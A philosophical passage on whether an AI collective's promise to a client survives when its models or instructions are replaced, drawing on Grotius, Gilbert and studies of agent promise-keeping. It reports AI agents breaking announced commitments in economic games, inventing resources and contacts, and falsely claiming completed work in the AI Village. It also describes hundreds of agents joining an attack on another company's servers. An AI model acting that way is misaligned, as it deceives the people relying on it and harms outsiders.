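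The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius answered this question in 1625. In *In What Cases Jurisdiction and Property Cease*, a chapter of his treatise on war and peace, he argues that a people is a body whose parts succeed one another, so it can be the same people after a hundred years even though none of its earlier members are alive. He mentions a Roman named Piso, who told the Athenians of his day that they were a mixture of all nations and not real Athenians, but also reproached them for their feeble efforts against Philip of Macedon centuries earlier. These charges conflict, because the second treats them as the same people who had opposed Philip.

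Grotius thinks that a people also survives a change of government. The Romans were one people under kings, consuls and emperors. A republic that becomes a monarchy still owes what it borrowed, because the people keeps the same rights and powers and only exercises them differently. A people ends if all its members perish or if it loses its "form and spirit". Capua lost its form after Rome defeated it. People could still live there, but they no longer formed a city because the Romans had abolished the senate, the public council and the magistrates.

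On both views, the city survives when new members join under an old constitution, which favors the client. Thursday's replacement is still a hard case for Grotius. His peoples lose their members a few at a time, and new citizens grow up among the old ones, whereas the operator may stop all three models before it starts their successors. K would then have no members for a few seconds, and the loss of all its members is one of the two things that end a people. But a committee whose members all resign on the same afternoon still has seats for someone to fill. Grotius's rule about extinction seems to suit bodies that can renew themselves only from within, and an outside operator fills K's roles.

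### Companies and their structures

The law gives different answers for different kinds of association. An Ohio statute, reproduced in the legal database Trellis, says that a claim against an unincorporated nonprofit association does not lapse merely because its members or managers change. In *John Goesele v. Joseph M Bimeler*, a nineteenth-century American case about a dead member's share in a community's property, the claimants' lawyers argued that if the community had been a partnership, it had dissolved at his death or at the first change in its membership. Companies outlast their staff partly because lawmakers chose to allow it, which nobody has done for AI collectives.

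In 1979 the philosopher Peter French offered a reason that does not depend on a statute. He argued that every company has an internal decision structure, which consists of a chart of positions and levels of responsibility, and rules for recognising which decisions by people in those positions count as the company's. When the directors vote as the rules require, the company itself acts, and it can act for reasons of its own, such as an established policy. Because the structure refers to positions, new directors can carry on where the old ones stopped.

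K's chart would consist of the three roles, and its rule might be that a message is K's if the checker has approved it and the planner has sent it. If Monday's promise went out that way, it was K's promise, and Thursday's planner answers the client in the same role as Monday's. If the group authorised the planner role, rather than a particular model, as its spokesperson in Pettit's sense, a new model in that role can speak for the group.

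A decision structure may show whose decision counts as the company's without showing that the company intends anything, so the doubt about whether groups really have intentions applies here too. That doubt counts against the claim that K could promise at all. If K could, French's structure explains fairly well how the promise could outlast the models.

### New models, new instructions, or both

In *Social Groups and the Problem of Persistence through Change*, Lasagni (2022) asks how much an organised group can change before it becomes a different group. On one view, a group is identical to its members, so a journal's editorial board becomes a different group when one editor retires. Lasagni starts from the rival view that a group is a set of members organised by a structure, which is a network of relations between positions. Critics object that this view makes members irrelevant and structure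 rigid, but she thinks it doesn't have to do either.

Some positions in a group require a particular occupant. When the band Florence and the Machine lost its drummer in 2018, fans still thought of it as the same band, but they probably would not have if the singer, Florence Welch, had left. Most roles in an AI collective are more like the drummer's. An exception would be a collective that the operator built around one model specially trained on the client's accounts. Replacing that model might end the collective, or the collective might survive but be unable to do what it had promised.

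A group's structure can also change within what Lasagni calls flexibility margins. She suggests looking for these margins in the social facts that give the group its structure. Italy's parliament shrank from 945 members to 600 after a referendum in 2020, and the natural explanation for its survival is that the change followed the country's own rules. An operator's set-up file might similarly allow for a second analyst or a different way of settling disagreements. Lasagni leaves open what happens when the founding facts change. They rarely change for a parliament, but an operator can rewrite a set-up file as easily as anything the file regulates.

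If the models stay the same but the operator rewrites the instructions so that the planner alone decides what the three used to vote on, K still owes the report, as in Grotius's case of a republic that becomes a monarchy. K also still owes the report if the operator sets the three to writing advertisements, just as a firm that moves from auditing into advertising still owes the last audit it sold. Aristotle might nonetheless call the three a different chorus. K would end as Capua did if the operator took away the shared task list, the rule for settling disagreements and the address for clients, and left three agents running separately. The models would all still exist, but they would no longer form a collective.

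The hardest case is when the operator changes the models and instructions together. If new models with new roles answer the client on Friday, only K's name and address may remain, and those are hardly enough to carry an obligation. But if the operator had changed the models on Thursday and the instructions a week later, each change alone would have left K in place, and the collective would have ended up with the same models and instructions. The timing seems to matter because a gradual change lets each version of the collective take up the unfinished business of the one before.

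That suggests how the client could keep its claim even if K has ended. Someone who buys a bakery and keeps the deposits customers paid for wedding cakes owes those customers cakes or refunds, although the buyer never promised them anything. A new collective that takes over the client's fee, accounts and half-finished draft would similarly find it hard to refuse the promise that came with them. Aristotle was right to separate the two questions, because a debt continues if the debtor is the same but can also pass to someone new.

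### Candidates for the continuing debtor

Four things could connect Monday's collective with Friday's: the models' weights (the numbers that make up each model), a named persona, the roles and instructions, and the record.

| Candidate | What would end it | On Thursday | If someone copies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Retraining or replacement | Ends | Every deployment of the model would owe the report |
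| Named persona | A new name or character, or loss of the text that describes it | Continues if the new models adopt it | Several agents could answer to one name |
| Group organised by roles and instructions | Disbanding, or changes beyond its flexibility margins | Continues | Two groups would hold one promise |
| Record | Deletion | Continues | A backup would be a second debtor |

The weights are the least plausible bearer of the obligation. The same weights may serve thousands of other customers at once, so if they owed a promised report, an agent using them to book someone's flights would owe it too. A small round of retraining would also end the obligation, even if nobody using the collective noticed a difference. The record of the promise is more durable, but it is only evidence that the promise was made and cannot write the report.

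A set of instructions, considered only as text, is not much more plausible as the debtor. Another operator could paste K's instructions into its own software, and the agents it started would owe K's client nothing. Lasagni stresses that many different groups can realise the same structure, so a group is never identical with its structure. The plausible debtor is therefore a particular group, organised by those roles and instructions, whose history includes the promise.

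Clients know an agent by its name, and an operator can give an old persona to a new model. Two studies from 2026 examined how stable such a persona is.

### An agent that stopped being Paul

Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, investigated a personal assistant called Paul, which ran on the model Claude Opus 4.5. A scheduler woke it regularly to check whether anything needed doing. In February 2026, its user sent it an ordinary greeting on the chat service Discord. In its reply, the agent referred to Paul as someone else and denied that it could send messages on Discord.

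A software fault caused the agent to lose its persona. The software put the description of Paul into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the conversation, only when it created a session. When it resumed a session, it sent the whole conversation, including everything Paul had written, but left out the description that told the model to be Paul. Fraile Navarro first suspected that the repeated automatic checks had made the agent gradually lose the persona, but the agent never failed in 46 tests in which the software supplied the description on every turn, including a word-for-word replay of the incident.

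In the main experiment, each session contained 1, 3, 7 or 15 automatic checks, followed by the user's greeting. In 20 sessions the software supplied the description every time, and none failed. In 40 sessions it supplied the description only at the start, and 37 failed in at least one of three ways: the agent treated Paul as another party, did not recognise that it was on Discord, or sent the user the code word it was meant to use when a check found nothing. Failure was no more likely after 15 checks than after one. In 20 sessions without the description, the agent had instead just talked with a person, with many references to its persona, and it never treated Paul as someone else. When the software restored the description just before the greeting, all ten sessions went normally, and a variant of the test gave the same result.

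An agent could return to normal conversation without returning as Paul. Of the 37 affected sessions, 13 returned to normal conversation after the user contradicted the agent. In one that didn't, the agent decided that the exchange was between the user and Paul and "not for me". In a larger follow-up, Fraile Navarro asked recovered agents who the user was talking to. Only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 agents that still had the description. He refined the scoring after the coders disagreed, but the original scoring gave a similar gap, 0 of 18 against 15 of 17. In another ten sessions, the user's greeting left out Paul's name. All ten agents seemed healthy but identified themselves as Claude when Fraile Navarro asked.

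If Paul had promised someone a report, the software could have shown the agent the full text of the promise, and the agent could still have failed to keep it because it mistook it for another agent's responsibility. Fraile Navarro did not test promises, and he used one model in one software system, so how often this would happen is unknown. An operator can guard against it by supplying the members' roles on every turn and by having the record name K, not a persona, as the party that owes the report.

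The results also make it unlikely that the persona is the party that owes the report. If Paul owed it, the obligation would have vanished whenever the software dropped a block of text and returned whenever someone restored it, often without the user being able to tell. An agent's answer to "who am I talking to?" doesn't settle who owes what either. A new employee who says "I'm Anna, and I never promised you anything" may be right, but the firm still owes the customer what it promised.

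### An agent with its identity in a document

Tanner (2026), in *Measuring What Persists*, describes Ada, an agent whose designers deliberately put its identity outside the model. Ada runs on a Claude Sonnet model and has no memory of its own between sessions. Software gives each session notes from earlier ones and a document called the Card, which contains a fixed statement of who Ada is, eleven values, a description of its voice, and sample replies from past sessions.

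Tanner asked the same questions many times with and without the Card. When he asked for a status update on its research, the model without the Card began all 200 replies with the same words, while Ada began them in 55 different ways. He measured the distance between the two sets of openings, P and Q, as

d(P, Q) = √JSD(P, Q), where JSD(P, Q) = ½ D_KL(P ‖ M) + ½ D_KL(Q ‖ M) and M = ½(P + Q).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence, JSD, compares each distribution with their average M. The distance d is zero if the distributions are identical and reaches its maximum, √ln 2 or about 0.83, if they have nothing in common. It was at the maximum for the status update, but only 0.28 when Tanner challenged Ada to prove that it had a persistent identity. Tanner thinks the model's training had already given it firm habits for answering such challenges. Ada's behaviour therefore depended on both the document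 and the model, and the model contributed more to some answers than to others.

Supplying the document again did not always bring Ada back. Tanner gave Ada a conversation history with ten turns of pressure to flatter and agree, which moved its replies 0.62 away from its usual ones. The distance was still 0.62 after he reinserted the Card. Paul's description had worked every time, but Paul had not been under that kind of pressure, and Tanner had no control condition to show whether any single message could have worked. He also withdrew an apparent finding that Ada's character faded in very long conversations, which came from padding the conversation with repeated text. With varied text, he found no change up to 150,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Ada was the only agent he studied, it contributed to the research, and he rated the quality of its answers himself.

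Tanner describes the design as independent of any particular model, but he tested it on only one, and Fraile Navarro also used only one. Neither study therefore reproduced the Thursday case, in which a different model takes over the old instructions. Even a perfect result would not settle whether the obligation survives, because a copy of Ada that had promised nothing could pass the same test, just as a copy of the planner could pass Menon's.

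### Two collectives with one promise

Suppose the operator had used K's instructions and log to start a second collective on Wednesday night, so that K became K₁ and K₂. Both logs would contain Monday's promise, and members of both collectives could write "we promised" with equal justification.

States also divide. Grotius holds that when one state becomes several, they must either manage what it held in common together or divide it in fair proportions. He is discussing what the old state owned, but the same two options exist for what it owed. A debt of money divides easily. Half an audited report is of little use to anyone, so K₁ and K₂ would have to treat the promise as common business:

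C({K₁, K₂}, client, true, deliver the audited report by Friday).

One delivery would then discharge them both. If each owed a whole report, copying K would have given the client more than anyone promised. The practical danger is that each collective leaves the work to the other, or that both deliver conflicting audits.

Grotius treats a colony differently, as a new people that has its own rights but still owes its mother country respect. If the operator kept K₁ on the client's account and started K₂ to serve other customers, K₂ would resemble a colony, and K₁ alone would owe the report. Most people would probably agree, as long as something distinguishes the two, such as which one receives the client's messages.

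It gives the wrong result for promises not to do something. Suppose K had also promised to keep the client's accounts confidential. K₂ has the accounts too, and if it started free of K's promises, an operator could escape any duty of confidentiality by making a copy and letting the copy disclose the information. A promise of confidentiality therefore has to bind every copy that has the information, even though a single copy can fulfil a promise to deliver one report.

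The agreement about checking would be harder for K₁ and K₂ to share. If it had six parties, K₁'s planner could not drop the rule unless K₂'s checker agreed, even though the two might never exchange a message. It is simpler to say that copying produced two agreements with the same content, each among three members. Collectives can also merge. Grotius thinks that peoples who unite share their rights, as the Sabines and Romans did. A merged collective would presumably also take on both sets of promises, even if it could not keep them all.

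### How a new member joins

If K survived Thursday, it owes the client the report whether or not the new models have accepted anything, just as a firm still owes its debts whether or not new staff have agreed to them. The agreement about checking was between the members themselves, so on Gilbert's theory it cannot bind Thursday's models until they have exercised their own wills.

Gilbert (2011), in *Foundations and Consequences of Collective Moral Responsibility*, allows a newcomer to "sign on" to an existing joint commitment if all the relevant parties express their readiness. The newcomer then has the same standing as the others, who can't cancel the commitment without its agreement. If the operator had replaced the models one at a time, the old analyst and checker could have admitted a new planner, and the two remaining members could have admitted each later replacement. None of Monday's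 parties would have been left by evening, but the agreement could still have been the same one. Because the operator replaced all three together, nobody was left to admit the new models.

This is also a problem for the promise to the client. Gilbert thinks that social groups consist of people who are jointly committed. If no newcomer joined K's commitments while an earlier member was there, K has ended as a group in her sense, although it has survived in French's sense. A company avoids the problem if its owners and directors stay when its staff leave. K has no members who stay on like this, so on Gilbert's theory a sudden replacement endangers the promise much more than a gradual one.

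Monday's members could have tried to admit their successors in advance by writing in the log that any model taking over a role may join by posting "agreed". Gilbert's theory has some room for this. In a review of her book *A Theory of Political Obligation*, Lefkowitz explains that people can commit themselves with others they know only under a description, such as "people living on the island". Smith (2007), also reviewing the book, adds that the expressions of readiness can be scattered over time. But the parties must also have common knowledge of these expressions, and Monday's models cannot know who posted on Thursday.

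The three newcomers can know this about one another, so by posting "agreed" they would at least make a new agreement among themselves. They might also be continuing Monday's agreement. The difference would matter if the new planner had sent out an unchecked document an hour before anyone posted, because that would be a breach only if Monday's agreement was still in force and the planner was already a party to it.

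Most new members will read a briefing and start work without posting anything. Reading the briefing cannot be enough to accept the agreement, since the others may not know it happened, and one can read a rule without accepting it. Starting work might be enough. Lefkowitz explains that an action can express readiness if the circumstances make its meaning clear, and that people need not enter a joint commitment deliberately, though they must be aware that they will owe the others something as a result. Smith gives the example of someone who silently accepts an aggressive "We're leaving" from a spouse. A new checker that reads the rule and returns the first draft with corrections could be accepting the agreement in much the same way, if all three understand that starting work means accepting it.

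However, the software would have set the checker to work on that draft anyway. Smith compares a mere resident of a society to a swallowed coin, which is inside the body but not part of it, and a member to a liver, which is part of it. A model that does its task because its instructions require it may likewise be inside the collective without being part of it. It would look more like a member if it objected when another agent ignored the rule.

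One can object that none of this amounts to consent, since the new checker did not apply for its role and cannot decline it. Gilbert would reply that joint commitment requires no strong form of voluntariness, and that people can create one under considerable pressure. Pettit similarly holds that the members of a group agent must acquiesce intentionally but need not do so voluntarily. Smith notes that Gilbert's view is unusual because all the members together create each member's obligation, whereas in a traditional social contract each member's obligation comes from that member's own consent. For Gilbert, then, all the members, including the newcomer, establish the group's claim on the newcomer's conduct, rather than the newcomer granting it alone.

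Lefkowitz doubts that a commitment made under pressure gives anyone a reason to keep it. He discusses Gilbert's case of Carol, a burglar who makes Jack promise at gunpoint not to call the police. Gilbert thinks Jack has an obligation to Carol, though not a moral one, because Carol can rebuke him by citing his promise. Lefkowitz agrees that her rebuke would make sense, whereas it would be bizarre coming from Fran, another burglar, who had extracted no promise. But he thinks this shows only that the promise makes the rebuke intelligible. In his view, Jack would not be irrational to call the police purely out of self-interest.

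Jack could at least have refused, though the consequences would have been terrible, whereas a model whose instructions dictate the word "agreed" has probably not expressed any readiness. If the new members do have some say, their agreement is still useful on Lefkowitz's view. The checker could cite it when the planner sends out an unchecked draft, and the planner would understand the complaint. But the planner would need a reason to comply other than the agreement, such as the client's need for a report without errors.

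## Whether AI agents can and do keep their commitments

Even if K still owes the client a report on Friday, K may never deliver it. How reliably AI agents keep their commitments is largely a practical question, but it also affects whether they can make binding commitments at all. A promise that nobody could ever have kept is defective from the start, and on Vranas's view it creates no obligation to perform. The person who received it still has a complaint. Someone who sells tickets for a concert in a hall that has already closed cannot owe the buyers the concert, but owes them a refund and should have told them the hall had closed before they paid.

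Performance matters differently for expectation theories because it affects whether clients believe what agents announce. If agents regularly failed to do what they announced, and clients knew it, the agents would be like the friend in Scanlon's example, whom nobody believes.

### Promises that nothing can carry out

An assistant that runs only when its user writes to it cannot send a reminder tomorrow morning. If it promises to, the promise is empty in Tang and colleagues' sense. They distinguish three ways a promise can be empty. In a capability failure, the agent has no tool for the promised act, such as sending an email. In a temporal failure, the agent will not be running at the promised time and has no scheduler to start it. In an agentive failure, someone else would have to act and the agent cannot get them to, as when it writes that a colleague will call back. Monday's promise to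 the client could be empty in any of these ways. K might have no access to the accounts, there might be nothing to start its members before Friday, or the planner might have no channel for assigning work to the analyst and the checker.

To keep a promise, an agent that has the right tool must also use it. If an agent with a scheduler writes "I'll remind you at nine" but schedules nothing, no reminder will come, even though the agent could have kept its promise. Tang and colleagues call a promise "anchored" only if the agent calls a suitable tool in the same turn. They also count it as a failure when an agent falsely reports that it has done something, such as writing "Reminder set" when no reminder exists.

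The test used 293 requests that invite a promise. They asked for reminders, for news of some event, for a call from a human, for something to arrive later, or for the assistant to remember a fact next time. Slightly more than half came from templates, and the rest from voice-assistant commands and customer-support messages. Gemma 4 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Ministral 3 14B, four small open-weight models that anyone can download and run, answered every request in five set-ups. The table gives the share of failed responses when the models had only a general instruction to be helpful and no information about when they would run.

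| Set-up | What the agent can use | Failed responses |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | Nothing | 45.9% |
| Basic tools | Clock, calculator, document search | 32.8% |
| Scheduler | Basic tools, plus reminders and scheduled tasks | 14.8% |
| Memory | Basic tools, plus notes that last between conversations | 28.8% |
| Delegation | Basic tools, plus requests to a human team | 23.7% |

Without tools, 37.2% of responses contained an empty promise and another 8.7% falsely reported an action as done. In 41.2%, the model openly declined or told the user how to get the result without the model's help. The models did worst when asked to remember something for next time. In tests that also included a customer-support version of the assistant, 82% of responses to these requests failed. Promises to remember are also the ones that a restart most directly breaks.

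Llama promised most freely and failed in half of its responses without tools, but when it had a scheduler, it backed 77.1% of its responses with a scheduler call, far more than the other three models did. Gemma and Qwen were more careful without tools, but when they had the scheduler, they still refused some reminders that they could have set.

A much stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, failed in only 4.4% of its responses without tools, mainly because it declined in 81.6% of them. It never falsely reported an action as done in any set-up. When it had a scheduler, it often asked a question before acting, and it failed to make the necessary call for only 1.2% of its promises. GPT-6.1 Sol also graded all the responses, including its own, so its results are less reliable than those of the small models. Two human annotators checked a sample of the small models' responses and judged about three in ten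 of the failures it had flagged to be harmless. Even after discounting all such false alarms, Tang and colleagues put the small models' failure rate without tools at 31.5% or more.

They also tried three remedies on the small models. The simplest was to tell the model when it would run and what it would remember. A stronger one added instructions, such as never to promise a later action without scheduling it first. In the third, software checked each finished reply and had the same model rewrite any that failed. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

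| Remedy | Failures, no tools | Failures, scheduler | Refusals of feasible requests, scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Adding instructions | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Checking and rewriting | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Rewriting worked best, but it never added the missing tool call, so it reduced the number of bad promises without increasing the number of kept ones. This still helps, because a user who would have received an empty promise of a reminder instead learns that there will be no reminder and can set an alarm.

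The customer-support assistant is the closest to the planner's case, because it spoke for a company. It failed less often than the general assistant. Without tools, 27.3% of its promises were that a colleague or a team would do something, compared with 1.3% for the general assistant. Once it could file requests with a human team, it could keep these promises by filing a request. An operator that wants the planner to write "we will deliver" should therefore give it a way to assign work to the others, and check that the planner uses it.

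All the tools in these tests were simulated, and Tang and colleagues checked only that the agent had called the right kind of tool. A reminder set for the wrong day would have passed. Tang and colleagues also didn't cover what an agent should do if somebody cancels the promise, which Wei and colleagues tested. The results therefore show how often agents make promises they could keep, not how often they keep them.

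### Acting on an announcement someone else chose

An agent that can keep its word may still find something it would rather do. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, studied this with six standard games from economics. In one of them, n diners split a bill equally, and each orders a cheap or an expensive dish. Diner i's payoff is

u_i = J(a_i) − (1/n) Σ_j C(a_j),

where a_i is the dish that diner i orders, J is the enjoyment it brings (5 if cheap, 10 if expensive) and C is its price (2 or 8). If everyone orders the cheap dish, each diner gets 3, and if everyone orders the expensive one, each gets 2. But in a group of five, a diner who switches from cheap to expensive enjoys the meal by 5 more and pays only 1.2 more, whatever the others order. It pays to announce the cheap dish, hope that the others order it, and then order the expensive one.

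The researchers told each model what it and the other players had announced, and asked what it would actually do. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-v3.2, Llama-3.3-70B and two sizes of Qwen3. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, with rates from 29.4% for the smaller Qwen3 model to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. The rates hardly changed with group size.

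The researchers assigned every announcement so that all the models would face the same scenarios, and each model only read that it had "publicly announced" something. Shi and colleagues suggest that a model willing to depart from an assigned commitment would probably depart from one it chose as well. This is doubtful, because people usually feel less bound by commitments that someone else made for them. But the test imitates a replacement's situation fairly well, because Thursday's planner also reads that it has announced something, in a log written before it started.

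The 56.6% figure has serious limits as evidence about inherited promises. The instructions told each model to maximise its own payoff, departing from an announcement carried no penalty, and each game was played once. The other players also would not have objected to many of the departures. For example, a model that announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one counted as breaking its word, even though the other diners would have welcomed the change. By Searle's conditions, an announcement is not a promise to hearers who would rather the speaker abandoned it. When a departure could benefit the model without harming the group, the models departed in 72.9% of cases on average. When a profitable departure would harm the group, they did so in 38.4% of cases, which is closer to what people mean by a broken promise.

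The results for GPT-5 suggest that it was ignoring its commitments rather than breaking them. It departed from its announcement in exactly half of the dinner scenarios, always by switching from the cheap dish to the expensive one. Since it announced the cheap dish in half of the scenarios, it must have ordered the expensive one every time, whatever it had announced. The smaller Qwen3 model rarely departed from its announcements, but this is not clear evidence of fidelity. It often stuck to its announcement when another move would have given it a higher payoff and harmed nobody, perhaps because it had not worked out that the move was available.

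Another model, GPT-5.1, rated the reasoning that accompanied 20,428 departures on a five-point scale. The lowest score meant that the reasoning did not mention the announcement, and the highest meant that it discussed matters such as whether anyone would find out. For most models, most departures scored low. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main problem is that models pursue the payoff without reflection, and that deliberate deception is less common. However, the prompt asked only for "brief reasoning", so a model may have considered its announcement without mentioning it.

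If successors treat a logged commitment as one more fact about the situation, an entry such as "announced: report by Friday" may not affect them much. The log could also record that a client accepted the promise, has made plans around it and has not released anyone from it. A new planner would then have the reasons that most theories of promising rely on. This would be simple to test, but Shi and colleagues used only the announcement throughout.

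### When models choose their own words

In a second study by an overlapping team, *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let newer models make their own announcements. GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 played versions of the same games in groups of five for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, and then acted. Afterwards it saw what everyone had done and rated its trust in each of the others, and it could read those ratings in the next round.

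How often a model broke its promises depended heavily on the game. The table shows the extremes for groups in which all five agents ran on the same model.

| Model | Lowest rate of broken announcements | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3%, joint project | 96.7%, dinner |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0%, joint project | 61.9%, volunteering |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 10.2%, shared fishery | 98.6%, crowded bar |

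In the joint project, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort anyone makes, so an agent that slacks reduces its own reward. Claude's perfect record of keeping its word there may therefore be due more to the game's rewards than to respect for its promises. In the volunteering game, one player must accept a smaller reward than the others, or all of them lose, so an agent that has offered to volunteer does better if someone else does it instead. An audited report is like the joint project if each member of K wants the report to be good, and like the volunteering game if each wants another member to do the tedious checks.

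In the games where models broke their word most, the private plan for more than 90% of the broken announcements already named one action to announce and another to take. This looks much more deliberate than the departures in the earlier study. But the prompt for the plan had asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say in public, which hints that the two might differ. Shi and colleagues also point out that a written plan may not reveal what produced the behaviour.

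Experience made some of the models more truthful. In the dinner game, all the Claude agents broke their announcements in the first round, but only 6% did in the second, and the rate then stayed between 12% and 28%. But becoming more truthful did not always make the agents more cooperative. When GPT-5.2 and Claude played together, both began by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one about nine times in ten. By the fourth round they were ordering what they announced, but they were announcing the expensive dish, which the others did not want them to order. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 out of 5, although each still received 2 per round, when they could all have had 3.

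GPT-6.1 Sol's low failure rate in Tang and colleagues' tests has partly the same explanation. On Scanlon's view this is still progress, since a promise creates a reasonable expectation only if the promisor doesn't make promises lightly. But a client choosing a supplier would want to know both how many useful promises the agents make and what share they keep.

Mixed groups could go badly for one of the models. A single Llama agent dining with four Claude agents received an average of 0.02 per round, while the Claude agents received 2.62. Shi and colleagues think that Llama treated the others' announcements as commitments and adjusted to them, whereas GPT-5.2 and Claude treated them as what game theorists call cheap talk, messages that are free to send and bind nobody. A simpler explanation may be that Llama favoured the cheap dish whatever anyone announced, since agents in all-Llama groups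 announced the expensive dish and nearly all ordered the cheap one. The payoff gaps were also much smaller in the other games.

An operator cannot assume that a new model will treat an announcement as the old one did. The checker may have relied on the planner's "agreed" on Monday, but on Thursday a new planner may post the same word without it affecting what the planner does. Under Gilbert's theory, the checker would be entitled to complain if the new planner had really joined the agreement, but by then the unchecked document would have gone out. Shi and colleagues recommend testing the particular combination of models before relying on it, which for a collective like K would mean repeating the test each time a member is replaced.

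### Undertakings in the AI Village

Games simplify everything except the choice between keeping and breaking one's word, whereas the AI Village, run by the research project AI Digest, is more like an office. Its agents, built on models from several companies, each have a computer, a memory file and access to a group chat, and they spend weeks on goals such as raising money for charity. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that 19 models worked on 16 goals between April and December 2025. With help from people in the chat, the agents raised about $2,000 and organised an event in a park that 23 people attended. By inviting people to the park at a given time, the agents committed themselves to holding something there, and the event took place.

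The agents also made promises to one another that they could not keep. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes an agent running on OpenAI's o3 that insisted the whole team could rely on it to call venues because it had a phone, which it did not. This is the kind of capability failure Tang and colleagues describe, except that the agent let down other members of its group. The same agent invented a list of 93 contacts, and the others each lost more than eight hours because they believed it existed. Another agent, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, reported sending promotional emails and setting up web pages for its online shop, until a follower of the project wrote to say that none of this had happened.

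False claims also got into the records. A charity declined to use a benefits calculator that the agents had built. One agent told the others that the charity had "validated" the calculator, and within days several were telling other organisations that the charity was using it. One of them, Claude Opus 4.1, had received the rejection itself. Its memory file contained both the rejection and the claim of validation, and its emails repeated the claim. If K's log contained both the client's refusal to extend the deadline and a colleague's note that an extension looked likely, a restarted member might similarly act on the more convenient entry.

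The newer models that joined late in 2025 did better. Tekofsky reports that GPT-5.2 did not share o3's habits of abandoning its goals and inventing resources. Nobody counted how many commitments the agents made or kept, so the project provides no rates. It has one copy of each model, with one history, and Tekofsky describes the episodes as existence proofs.

By 2026 the Village had grown to 27 agents running eight hours a day. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026) describes how they pass work to their later selves. After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file, and when the file grows too long, it summarizes the file and continues from the summary. Conclusions such as "I verified before reporting" tend to survive, while the doubts and reasons behind them disappear. An agent can check its log of actions within a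 session if something looks wrong, but after several summaries it has only the conclusion.

The agents know about this weakness and write a great deal to make up for it, including handoff notes, onboarding guides and lists of lessons learned, but they mostly don't consult what they've written. Nobody directs new agents to the guides, and agents rediscover lessons that others have already written down, even though they can search the Village's whole history. K's members might likewise never look up the promise to the client unless the software showed it to them or another member mentioned it.

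### A promise on a message board

On a message board in 2026, another agent did bring it up. *The Hermon Moment* (Grinbaum, 2026) discusses the case, drawing on an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board. About 700 later took part in an attack on another company's servers.

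The work continued as individual agents came and went. One agent that had helped set up the main board gave a dossier of its results to another, which became an important coordinator and assigned tasks to many others. When coordinators disappeared, successors took over their projects. The agents also developed words for claiming a task or calling a halt, and these conventions were already in use when later agents arrived.

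One agent promised to take part in an experiment that might end its own run but would give the others useful information. It had written "We should obey collective" in its reasoning, but then asked for a delay. Another agent reminded it to "please honor commit", and the first agent's reasoning ended with "We'll honor".

The exchange follows Gilbert's description closely. One party tries to put off its part, another cites the commitment and demands that it act, and the first gives way. Gilbert thinks such obligations can hold even when the project is bad, so that a burglar's lookout can owe the burglar something. But it is hard to tell how much the promise contributed. A model that tends to do what others ask might have gone ahead just as readily if asked to start without any mention of a commitment. Grinbaum treats the agent's reasoning as a record of the reasons it gave, which may not be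 what caused its behaviour, and he leaves open how typical the published exchanges are.

He uses "the Board" to mean the social order that developed through these messages, not the software that stored them. He thinks the Board had authority in a practical sense, because agents treated its demands as reasons to act, even when acting had drawbacks. He denies that this made it a full group agent or a person who could be responsible for anything. Its membership kept changing, its boundaries were porous, and it had no stable definition. It had no single procedure for making decisions and no mechanism for holding it responsible. Even its most visible coordinator was not the main coordinator of the attack.

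Changing membership is the weakest of these reasons, since companies and cities survive it. The lack of a decision procedure matters much more. K has a rule for settling disagreements and a role whose messages count as K's, so a client can find out what K has committed to and whom to write to. On the Board, any agent could write "we will", and nothing determined whether it spoke for the rest. On Gilbert's theory, two agents there could perhaps owe each other something. But if one of them had promised an outsider a report by Friday, the outsider would have had a claim, at most, against that agent or whoever was running it.

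## Release from a commitment and binding oneself

A promisee can release the promisor, so if the client writes to K on Wednesday, "Don't bother with the report," the agents can stop work. If the message comes from a manager at the operator or another agent in the channel, K still owes the report unless the client has authorised the sender to cancel it or has accepted a rule that lets the sender do so.

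The power of release is part of what a promisee gets from a promise. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gives the promisee a "temporary authority or sovereignty" over the promisor in one specific matter. Someone with that authority can insist on the report, let the matter drop, or ask a colleague to decide. Wei and colleagues call this position standing. For a commitment c with creditor y, the people who have it are

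St(c) = {y} ∪ {z : y named z to decide on c} ∪ {z : π lets z release c},

where π is the operator's policy. Seniority does not appear in the formula. Standing also attaches to one promise at a time, so a colleague whom Alice has asked to deal with her room booking can cancel the booking but not her order for monitors.

Rank can still matter indirectly. If the client is a company, its finance director may be able to cancel a report that a junior employee ordered, because the company is the promisee and has authorised the director to speak for it. An equally senior person at another company could not cancel it.

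The last part of the formula needs a restriction when the operator's own collective is the debtor. Wei and colleagues consider a single company whose policy governs both the assistant and the staff to whom it makes promises, whereas K's client is an outsider. If the operator wrote into K's instructions that it may cancel any promise, K would still be bound by its promise to the client unless the client had agreed to that term. Otherwise any debtor could escape its commitments by adopting a policy. The operator can order the agents to stop work on the report, but that would breach the promise rather than release K from it.

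### Whose cancellation agents obey

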